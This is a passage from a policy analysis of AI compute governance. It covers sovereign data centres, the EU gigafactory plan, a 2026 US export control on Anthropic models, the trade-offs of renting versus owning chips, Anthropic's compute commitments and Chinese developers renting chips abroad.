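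One study found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of reported investment. It counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the study used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
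|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value. Chinese companies' projects outside China made up only about 1% of the total investment.

The biggest weakness in the data is that 36% of the investment has no known operator, partly because many projects were still being planned. American operators account for 75% of the investment where the operator is known. Their share of the total could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the unknown operators are American, to 84%, if all of them are. The search was also for "sovereign" projects, so it may have missed private data centres that nobody described that way, and it ended before the large Gulf deals of 2025.

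Richardson and colleagues went on to estimate that the United States could claim authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They took the 54% that is on American soil and added 48% of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The 54% comes from a count of very large data centres, many of which do little AI work. Epoch AI's newer figures for AI compute put 72% in the United States and 10% in China. If American companies operate 56% of the remaining 18%, as they do for the AI projects in the study, about 82% of AI compute could be within the American government's reach.

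Many of these countries therefore have only the first degree of independence. This is useful to people who want to govern AI through compute, because the US government can regulate chips abroad through the American companies that operate them. Export controls are poorly suited to regulating chips that have already left the United States.

Many countries host little or no AI compute. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) mapped where public cloud companies offer AI chips. According to the summary in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026), a few countries form a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" has chips suited mainly to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" has no meaningful AI compute. The map leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers,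 so some countries have more compute than it shows. It also classifies countries by where the chips are, so a country in the Compute North may still depend on American operators for nearly all of them.

### What governments are building

The European Union has the largest public programme, a plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres where companies, universities and public bodies could train and run models. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the EU and its member states would provide up to €10 billion, and that the European Commission expects at least €20 billion more from private investors. Eighteen member states have joined.

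The EU could give up to €500 million to each of four AI gigafactories and up to €1 billion to each of three larger ones, for a total of up to €5 billion, which the participating states would match. However, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that only about €1 billion was committed, which is the most the EU would pay in the first of two phases. Most of the plan therefore still depends on later decisions and private money.

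Bids were due by 12 November 2026, and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027. Winners must open their sites within 18 months of signing their contracts, which probably means 2028 or early 2029. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, each of the smaller sites must start with at least as many advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful existing AI centre, and later triple its capacity.

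All seven together would still be small compared with the leading American developers. The first phase of Stargate UAE costs $30 billion for one gigawatt, and at that price €30 billion would pay for a little over one gigawatt. OpenAI alone was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Europe also has public supercomputers for science and AI. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER, in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and that Alice Recoque, a machine of the same class, should arrive in 2027. These rankings don't include most of the data centres that AI companies build for themselves.

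Other countries have smaller programmes. In its 2024 budget, Canada promised C$2 billion over five years for what became its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, which funds public supercomputers and helps companies build data centres or pay for computing time. In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Even using all of its capacity, Isambard-AI would need more than two months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

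Building also takes longer than governments plan. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers for 12% of the projects they studied, and for a quarter of those in France and the Netherlands.

### The export control of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version, inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, the company switched both off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).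 Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls of this kind. The order came after researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The commerce secretary wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

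Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which several weaker models could also find. Nearly 80 cybersecurity experts asked the White House to lift the order. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico the government had acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us".

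The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing. In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The White House later dropped that restriction too.

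Allied governments were alarmed. While the models were still offline, Chandler (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that Britain and the EU were lobbying for exemptions. Key (2026), in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, compared this to Britain's reliance on American technical support for its Trident nuclear missiles, but saw a new danger that allies could be locked out of a technology altogether. Key added that the disruption was small because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. It would have been much worse if hospitals or tax offices had depended on the model for a year.

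Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thought the US administration had used export controls because they were the strongest tool it could use quickly to deal with a cybersecurity problem at home, not because it wanted to put pressure on its allies. This is in some ways more worrying for the allies, since good relations with Washington offer little protection against a decision that isn't about them.

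The episode also showed how controls on models differ from controls on chips. A country that can't buy more chips still has its old ones, but it can lose access to a model in one evening and regain it just as quickly.

When access to a model is cut off, a country's own data centres are useful only if it also has a model that nobody can withdraw. They would not have helped a country keep Fable 5, because Anthropic does not give customers its models' weights. A French company with its own chips would have lost access along with everyone else. To keep working, it would have needed a French model or an open-weight one that it had already downloaded, and enough chips to run it.

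The June order also matters for AI safety because it showed that a government can take a model out of use worldwide within hours, as long as the developer controls every copy. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### Foreign chips in national data centres

Almost every national cluster depends on American chip designers. Richardson and colleagues found American designs in every AI project that disclosed its processors. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories, so Europe's plan for independence relies on continued American exports.

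For most countries, making competitive AI chips is many years away, if it is possible at all. China comes closest to an exception. Duffy notes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips.

Owning foreign chips is still safer than renting them, because an owner whose supplier stops selling can keep using its chips while it looks for another source. This advantage would shrink if chips came with the expiring licences or remote off switches that some supporters of compute governance want to study. A government that bought such chips would need continued consent from whoever could renew the licence or switch off the chips.

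### Enough compute to run models

National clusters also look too small to train the best models. Suppose the seven gigafactories had a million H100-equivalents between them, roughly the number one gigawatt could power at the end of 2025. One site training a single model for 100 days at 30% utilisation could do about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, could have done about 12 times as much. If the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, they will be around 25 times larger in two years. A shared public site is also unlikely to give one developer all its chips for three months.

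A country needs much less compute to run a finished model than to train one. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them, or two standard servers, can hold one copy with some memory to spare. A national cluster of 10,000 H100s could run about 600 copies, each answering many people at once. This could keep the most important public services going, though it would not replace commercial AI for a whole country.

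Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends that countries keep some less advanced AI capability of their own and make deals with several suppliers for access to the best models, rather than waste money trying to train one. The weak point of this plan is the supply of models to run at home. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Duffy reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Nobody can recall a model that a country has already downloaded, but its developer can stop publishing new versions, and a hidden loyalty in the model might be very hard to find.

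How well this works in the long run depends on the gap between the best models and the ones anyone can get, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the "frontier premium". If the gap stays small, a country can do well with open models and concentrate on using them widely. If it grows while AI advances quickly, Washington will have the means and the motive to keep the best systems for itself.

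In that case, Winter-Levy thinks many countries would gain more from supplying something the United States can't easily replace. The Netherlands, with ASML, is in a far stronger position than a country that has spent the same money on Nvidia chips. But few countries have anything comparable, and building it would take a long time.

### A joint project among middle powers

Countries too small to train a frontier model alone could do it together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, but together they can keep a real choice between the two. They could start by buying compute jointly, which should get them better terms.

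Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* goes further and proposes that such countries build advanced models together. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Fewer would be readily available for a joint project, because the figure includes people who left for American companies years ago and would have to be persuaded to come back.

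In an interview that Reed summarises, Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, compared with industry spending on chips and data centres that was approaching $1 trillion in 2026. If the full $500 billion went on data centres at the price of Stargate UAE, it would buy about 17 gigawatts. A group of rich democracies could afford this, though it is many times what the EU has planned. Governments would have to treat it like buying warplanes, with no expectation of a profit.

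Leicht expects the United States to resist a joint project, perhaps by blocking exports of Nvidia chips. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes the proposed response of threatening to withhold supplies such as ASML's machines. But that would hurt both sides, and the project would probably run out of chips before the United States ran out of lithography machines, since American companies already have most of the world's AI compute. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht still prefers mutual dependence and access deals, and sees a joint project as the answer only if frontier AI proves decisive and the United States proves unreliable.

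### More parties to a slowdown

If AI became dangerous enough that governments wanted to slow its development, an agreement between the United States and China would currently cover nearly all frontier training. A successful joint project would add another party that had to agree, and its members might be the least willing to stop because they would have just spent hundreds of billions of dollars catching up. The project would also add a competitor to a race that already gives developers reasons to neglect safety, and it would create another place where spies could steal a model.

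Clusters meant for running models are less of a problem. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is far too slow for the largest training runs, so an agreement that limited only those runs could mostly ignore it. But if the agreement also limited runs as small as 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would have to visit every country with such a cluster.

Supporters of sovereign compute can also reply that a slowdown currently depends on two governments, either of which can refuse. A country with its own compute, or with control over something those governments need, could press them to accept limits. A joint project could commit from the start to inspections and to stopping if the others did, and it would add one party to the negotiations rather than twenty. For people who fear that a few Americans could use AI to seize power, an independent frontier developer in another democracy would be worth making an agreement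 somewhat harder to reach.

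## Does it matter whether AI developers rent or own their compute?

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from other companies. Renting might make AI safer, because the owner of the chips could refuse to run a dangerous model. But it also gives more people a chance to steal the model, and lets competitors and governments put pressure on the developer. People who mainly fear losing control of AI may therefore judge renting differently from people who fear theft or a concentration of power.

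### Three ways to get chips

A developer can also lease a data centre directly, often along with the chips, instead of renting from a cloud company or owning both the chips and the site. It then runs its own software on the machines while another company looks after the building.

| | Cloud rental | Direct leasing | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the workload? | The cloud company sees how many chips are busy, for how long and how they are connected | The site operator sees power use and some network traffic | The developer; the electricity company sees power use |
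| Who can stop it? | The cloud company, remotely | The site operator, by cutting power or connections | The developer; the electricity company, by cutting power |
| Who can reach the model weights? | The developer's staff and some of the cloud company's engineers and technicians | The developer's staff and possibly the site operator's technicians | The developer's staff and contractors |
| Who can raise the price? | The cloud company, when the contract ends | The landlord and the chips' owner, when the leases end | Nobody, for chips already bought, though electricity may cost more |
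| Who can give the capacity to a rival? | The cloud company, when the contract ends | The landlord or the chips' owner, after the lease ends or the developer defaults | The developer, or its lenders if it defaults |

Contracts or encryption may limit these practical abilities. For example, a cloud company usually promises not to look at its customers' data.

When a developer leases compute directly, most of the cloud company's engineers are no longer involved, but the people who repair the machines still work for someone else. Direct leasing also makes a shutdown from outside less selective, because a site operator who wants to stop one job may have to cut the power to all of them.

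### Why renting might be safer

If an AI developer rents its chips, the cloud company's staff could lock it out using accounts that the developer does not manage. So if an AI system gained control of the developer's own computers, or a chief executive tried to use the system to seize power, the system or the executive would have to deceive or win over a second company. Cloud companies can also check their customers and report unusually large jobs.

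Renting also helps new companies compete. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors by June 2026 and still had almost $132 billion of it. It had reached the frontier without first paying for its own data centres. If every developer had to own its chips, there would probably be fewer at the frontier, and most would be parts of older, richer companies.

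However, a cloud company loses money when it turns a customer away, and it may lose much more if it has invested in that customer. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But a large investment doesn't always keep a supplier quiet. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards that led to the government's order in June. They found it by testing the model, which does not require owning the chips it runs on.

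A developer can also weaken this check by using several suppliers. Anthropic has built software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD at different cloud companies. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that this reduces Anthropic's dependence on any one supplier. A supplier that refused to run a model would then stop only part of the work.

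### Why renting might be more dangerous

Each data centre needs its own copy of the model's weights, so a developer with six suppliers has to trust six sets of technicians and security systems, and a spy needs to get past only one of them. But cloud companies have large security teams and long experience of protecting customers' data, so a young developer's own data centres would not necessarily be safer.

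Many of the suppliers also make competing models. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn things about its business that help them compete with it. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity because the cloud companies increasingly saw it as a competitor.

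Whether AI developers rent or own their compute affects the concentration of power. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they cannot outvote its founders, but their control of its chips may give them more influence than their shares do. If the three largest cloud companies all kept new capacity for themselves, an independent developer could fall behind even if no one broke a contract.

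### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, describes in unusual detail how a frontier developer gets its compute. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and left the total of its commitments blank. Forlini put the total at $542 billion to $567 billion, adding $417 billion in signed deals to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity arriving between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or $46.4 billion a year, so the commitments equalled about twelve years of revenue at that rate.

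An amended filing on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion through 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Revenue had also risen, to $17 billion in the third quarter, and the new total equals about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected spending that has no fixed dollar commitment.

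Those comparisons make the debt look worse than it is, because Anthropic has nineteen years to pay and its third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. It must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It must then pay about another $381 billion by the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. If revenue stops growing, the difficult years will therefore come soon.

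Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the largest contracts and the conditions for ending them. With the newer amounts for Google and Microsoft from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*, they are:

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | $161.2 billion | After five years | No, except after a default |
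| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
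| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

Most of this is nominally rental, but Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the chips. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," it wrote in an earlier draft quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. It said about 80% of the commitments in that draft either required payment regardless of use or could not be cancelled. The investment newsletter AdValorem reports in *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) that $213.8 billion of the later total depends on conditions or can be ended early. This leaves 76% firmly committed, close to the share in the earlier draft.

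Flexible compute is available, but it costs more. Anthropic wrote that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company went from an operating profit in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it attributed mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. A developer that wanted to be able to stop at any time would have to pay short-term prices for all its compute.

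### Renting from SpaceX

The SpaceX contract is the main exception. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Elon Musk had called Anthropic a threat to Western civilisation in February, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. By October, further deals had raised the price to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which it expects to do in December. That is more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter.

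After the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can leave with 90 days' notice. That would let a developer scale down quickly, but it also means Musk, whose company trains the competing Grok models, could give Anthropic three months to move a large part of its work elsewhere. A tenant that wanted the right to leave at short notice without giving its landlord the same right would probably have to pay for it.

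If Anthropic left, SpaceX could rent the chips to another company. Musk said in May that he was already talking to other companies about similar deals. A developer that gives up rented chips because it thinks AI is moving too fast may therefore slow only itself down, while a less careful developer gets the chips. A developer that owned its chips could at least leave them idle.

### The move to leased sites

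Anthropic is also trying to depend less on cloud companies. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports that Anthropic has discussed leasing up to one gigawatt of capacity directly from a developer mostly owned by the investment firm Apollo.

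This should reduce the number of competitors' employees who work near Anthropic's models, but it brings in lenders. In October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay, the new company can sell the equipment, and Broadcom will cover part of any loss, up to about $43 billion. A credit analyst quoted in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* considers the chips, which are Google-designed TPUs, harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. If the equipment were sold, Google would be one of the obvious buyers.

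Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warned that such guarantees protect individual lenders but may concentrate risk in the wider financial system. That concentration could also make it harder for a government to halt a dangerous training programme, because officials would have to consider how a halt might affect several of the country's largest banks.

### Could Anthropic afford to slow down?

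Long contracts limit a renter's freedom to cut spending. But a developer can sometimes pause without cutting spending, depending on what it stops doing.

If Anthropic stopped training more capable models but kept serving customers, it could probably pay its bills for a while. Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Because Anthropic has had more demand than it could meet, it could use research chips to serve customers during a pause, and the extra revenue might make a short pause profitable.

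A developer that paused alone could struggle to pay for its compute once competitors released better models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. As of June, they had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. If every leading developer paused together, customers would have no better model to switch to, and each developer could keep paying for its chips. Compute contracts therefore make a pause by one company much more expensive than a pause by the whole industry.

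If the problem was with a model already in use, Anthropic might have to switch off everything and lose its revenue. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It raised about $79 billion more by selling shares in November, and chip and cloud companies separately bought another $26 billion of shares, for a total of about $237 billion. If it spent all this on compute, it could meet its commitments for nearly two and a half years with no revenue. Salaries and other costs would shorten that, and lenders might panic long before the money ran out, but a shutdown of several months looks affordable.

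A permanent slowdown would be much harder to survive. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion and owe $452 billion for compute. Its cash could cover the $164 billion difference, but commissions and marketing would cost another $55 billion if they stayed at 19% of revenue. That would leave less than $20 billion for more than four years of salaries and everything else. Ending its SpaceX contracts in mid-2027 would save roughly $70 billion if they would otherwise run until May 2029, and that might be enough for the company to survive.

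These rough calculations, which treat all compute spending as fixed, suggest that Anthropic's cash gives it more freedom to pause than its rental contracts do. This freedom will shrink as larger payments come due, unless revenue keeps growing. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. But even a cautious growth forecast depends on the company continuing to sell better models.

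Some financing terms get worse for a developer if its growth falls short. Anthropic can pay part of its Broadcom rent with up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are debt that the lender can exchange for shares. If revenue doesn't meet agreed conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13%, and Broadcom may convert the notes at a 15% discount to the share price. On the full amount, the higher rate would add $1.7 billion a year in interest. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. These penalties are small relative to the commitments themselves, but they apply even if a developer grows slowly because it slowed down for safety.

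Shareholders have less power to force the company to hurry, because the seven founders together control 50.1% of votes on most matters and a separate trust chooses most of the board. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised, on the day the shares began trading, to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, whatever the business or political pressure. He had called for slower progress in September, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports both that call and the $900.9 billion. The blogger thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The arithmetic is consistent with that reading, at least for a long slowdown.

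### OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI

Google is in the strongest position to pause training. It owns its chips, designs many of them, and has a large advertising business to pay for them. If Google DeepMind stopped training, Google could use the chips for other products or rent them to cloud customers such as Anthropic. But no outside cloud company could refuse to run a dangerous Google model, so a check would have to come from Google's own staff, a court or a government.

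OpenAI's position is closer to Anthropic's because it rents most of its compute. Reuters compares Anthropic's commitments with the $500 billion Stargate plan, whose costs OpenAI expects to share with its partners. OpenAI's filing to sell shares is confidential, so investors cannot yet compare its contracts with Anthropic's in detail. If OpenAI's commitments are as firm as Anthropic's, it has the same reason to keep growing and needs a similar amount of cash to survive a long pause.

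A developer that owns its compute can also scale down, as SpaceXAI did when it rented out Colossus 1. It gave up chips it could have used for its own models, but the large rental income meant that scaling down cost it little. The chips went to a competitor, so this did not slow AI development overall.

Renting and owning compute can be similar in financial commitment and flexibility, but they still differ a lot in who can physically reach the chips and who can switch them off. A renter with a ten-year contract is financially much like an owner who borrowed money to buy the chips, and an owner who can find tenants is nearly as flexible as an hourly renter.

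### The Pentagon's attempt to isolate Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

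Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the American military. Hegseth's statement, taken literally, would have forced them to choose between that business and Anthropic. To keep their military contracts, they might have had to stop renting chips to Anthropic and selling its models, and Anthropic had no data centres of its own that could have replaced them. Renting from SpaceX would not have avoided the problem, since it is also a military contractor.

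The formal designation in March was much narrower. It restricted the use of Claude in Pentagon work but did not stop contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude to their other customers, and they went on supplying Anthropic with compute. Anthropic signed its $110 billion agreement with Amazon in April.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation under one law, but in April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other. The California court found in August that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law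 firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), says the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The ruling does not seem to have reduced Anthropic's access to chips. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion in the September draft to at least $47.2 billion in November, and Google's parent company and Microsoft both bought more Anthropic shares. The broad ban never took effect, so nobody knows whether the cloud companies would have obeyed it or fought it in court.

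Owning its data centres would have protected Anthropic from the worst immediate effects of such a ban, because nobody could have locked it out of chips it already had. But chip designers also sell to the military, so it might have had trouble buying more.

People who want governments to be able to stop a reckless developer may welcome this kind of pressure. But Anthropic's case should worry people who fear a seizure of power, because the government threatened a developer that had objected to mass surveillance. Legal limits on such orders, and judges willing to enforce them, probably matter more here than who owns the chips.

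### What would settle the question

No major cloud company is known to have stopped a frontier developer's training run because it looked dangerous. Such a case would be the best evidence that renting improves safety. It would help to know whether cloud contracts allow a supplier to stop a run, and whether a supplier that did so in good faith would still have to pay damages. If the contracts forbid it, renting adds a second company that can see warning signs but can do little about them without a government order.

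To learn whether renting compute affects the risk of theft, researchers would need to compare how often outsiders gain access to model weights through a supplier's staff and through the developer's own staff. Companies rarely publish such incidents, but they could report them confidentially to a regulator. Independent experts could also try to break into rented, leased and owned sites that run similar models.

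AI developers' freedom to pause may soon be tested. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" reach the point, defined in its safety policy, at which AI dramatically speeds up its research. Reaching that point would trigger extra safety rules. If those rules called for a delay, outsiders could see whether the company waited, how its lenders reacted, and whether another developer took the chips it gave up. A similar delay at Google would be a useful comparison, because Google would face the same competition but need the revenue far less.

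## Does renting chips abroad to Chinese developers weaken or preserve control?

A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia depends on their foreign owner, much as Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google. The United States left most of these rentals unregulated for years, then restricted them in November 2026. Supporters of the restriction mostly fear that China's army and intelligence services will benefit from advanced AI, or that the United States will lose a lead that could let it slow AI development safely. Some opponents share these fears but think a renter is easier to watch and stop than an owner.

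### Why a shipping rule misses renters

American export law covers a chip when it leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries, or changes hands inside one. If a Singaporean company buys Nvidia chips and installs them in Malaysia, the law applies to that shipment. A developer in Beijing can then rent those chips remotely, upload its code and training data, and download a finished model. The chips don't move or change owners, so the Commerce Department used to advise that the cloud company had exported nothing. Cloud companies have built their compliance systems on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

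The government did have some power over renting. WilmerHale reports that, according to BIS, an older rule required a licence when a Chinese company would use more than half of a data centre's compute. Tan writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) that BIS could also have set conditions on remote use in its chip export licences, but had chosen not to.

The November rule closes much of the gap by treating a new use of a chip as a transfer, even if the chip doesn't move. A data centre in Malaysia therefore needs a licence if it starts renting a Chinese company computing power above the rule's limit. The rule does not appear to cover chips inside the United States, where a sale to a local company isn't an export. Tan thinks Chinese companies have mostly avoided renting chips there because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home.

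### How much Chinese developers rent

Alibaba and ByteDance, which make the Qwen and Doubao models, were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres in 2025, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Offshore training had become more common since April, when the US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. The Chinese companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. DeepSeek, an exception, trained its models in China, where it had bought a large number of Nvidia chips before the export bans and had a team of Huawei engineers at its headquarters. Some work also has to stay in China because the big technology companies are not allowed to move private data abroad.

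Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* describes the largest known deal, Tencent's lease of 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia through Oracle. Tan reports two others: Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 chips in Indonesia. In 2026 Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, looked for clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, says Moonshot wanted them mainly for serving users, though one source also knew of interest in training. None of CNBC's sources said a deal had closed.

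The American limit of 750 H100s equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, so each of those chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. If all the rented chips were of this class and ran at 30% of their peak speed, the deals would compare as follows:

| Renter and place | Chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the American limit | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
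|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,200 | 7 | 75 days |
| Moonshot, Europe (sought) | 8,000 | 18,000 | 24 | 21 days |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 34,000 | 45 | 11 days |
| Tencent, Southeast Asia | 100,000 | 230,000 | 300 | under 2 days |

One argument against restrictions is that individual renters, such as INF Tech in Tan's example, have too few chips to train new frontier models. Tencent's larger lease weakens this argument because it would provide about 13% as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

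Nobody knows how much compute China rents, but King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals. The upper figure is roughly all the world's cloud capacity not taken by American frontier developers. King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range, if the reports are accurate.

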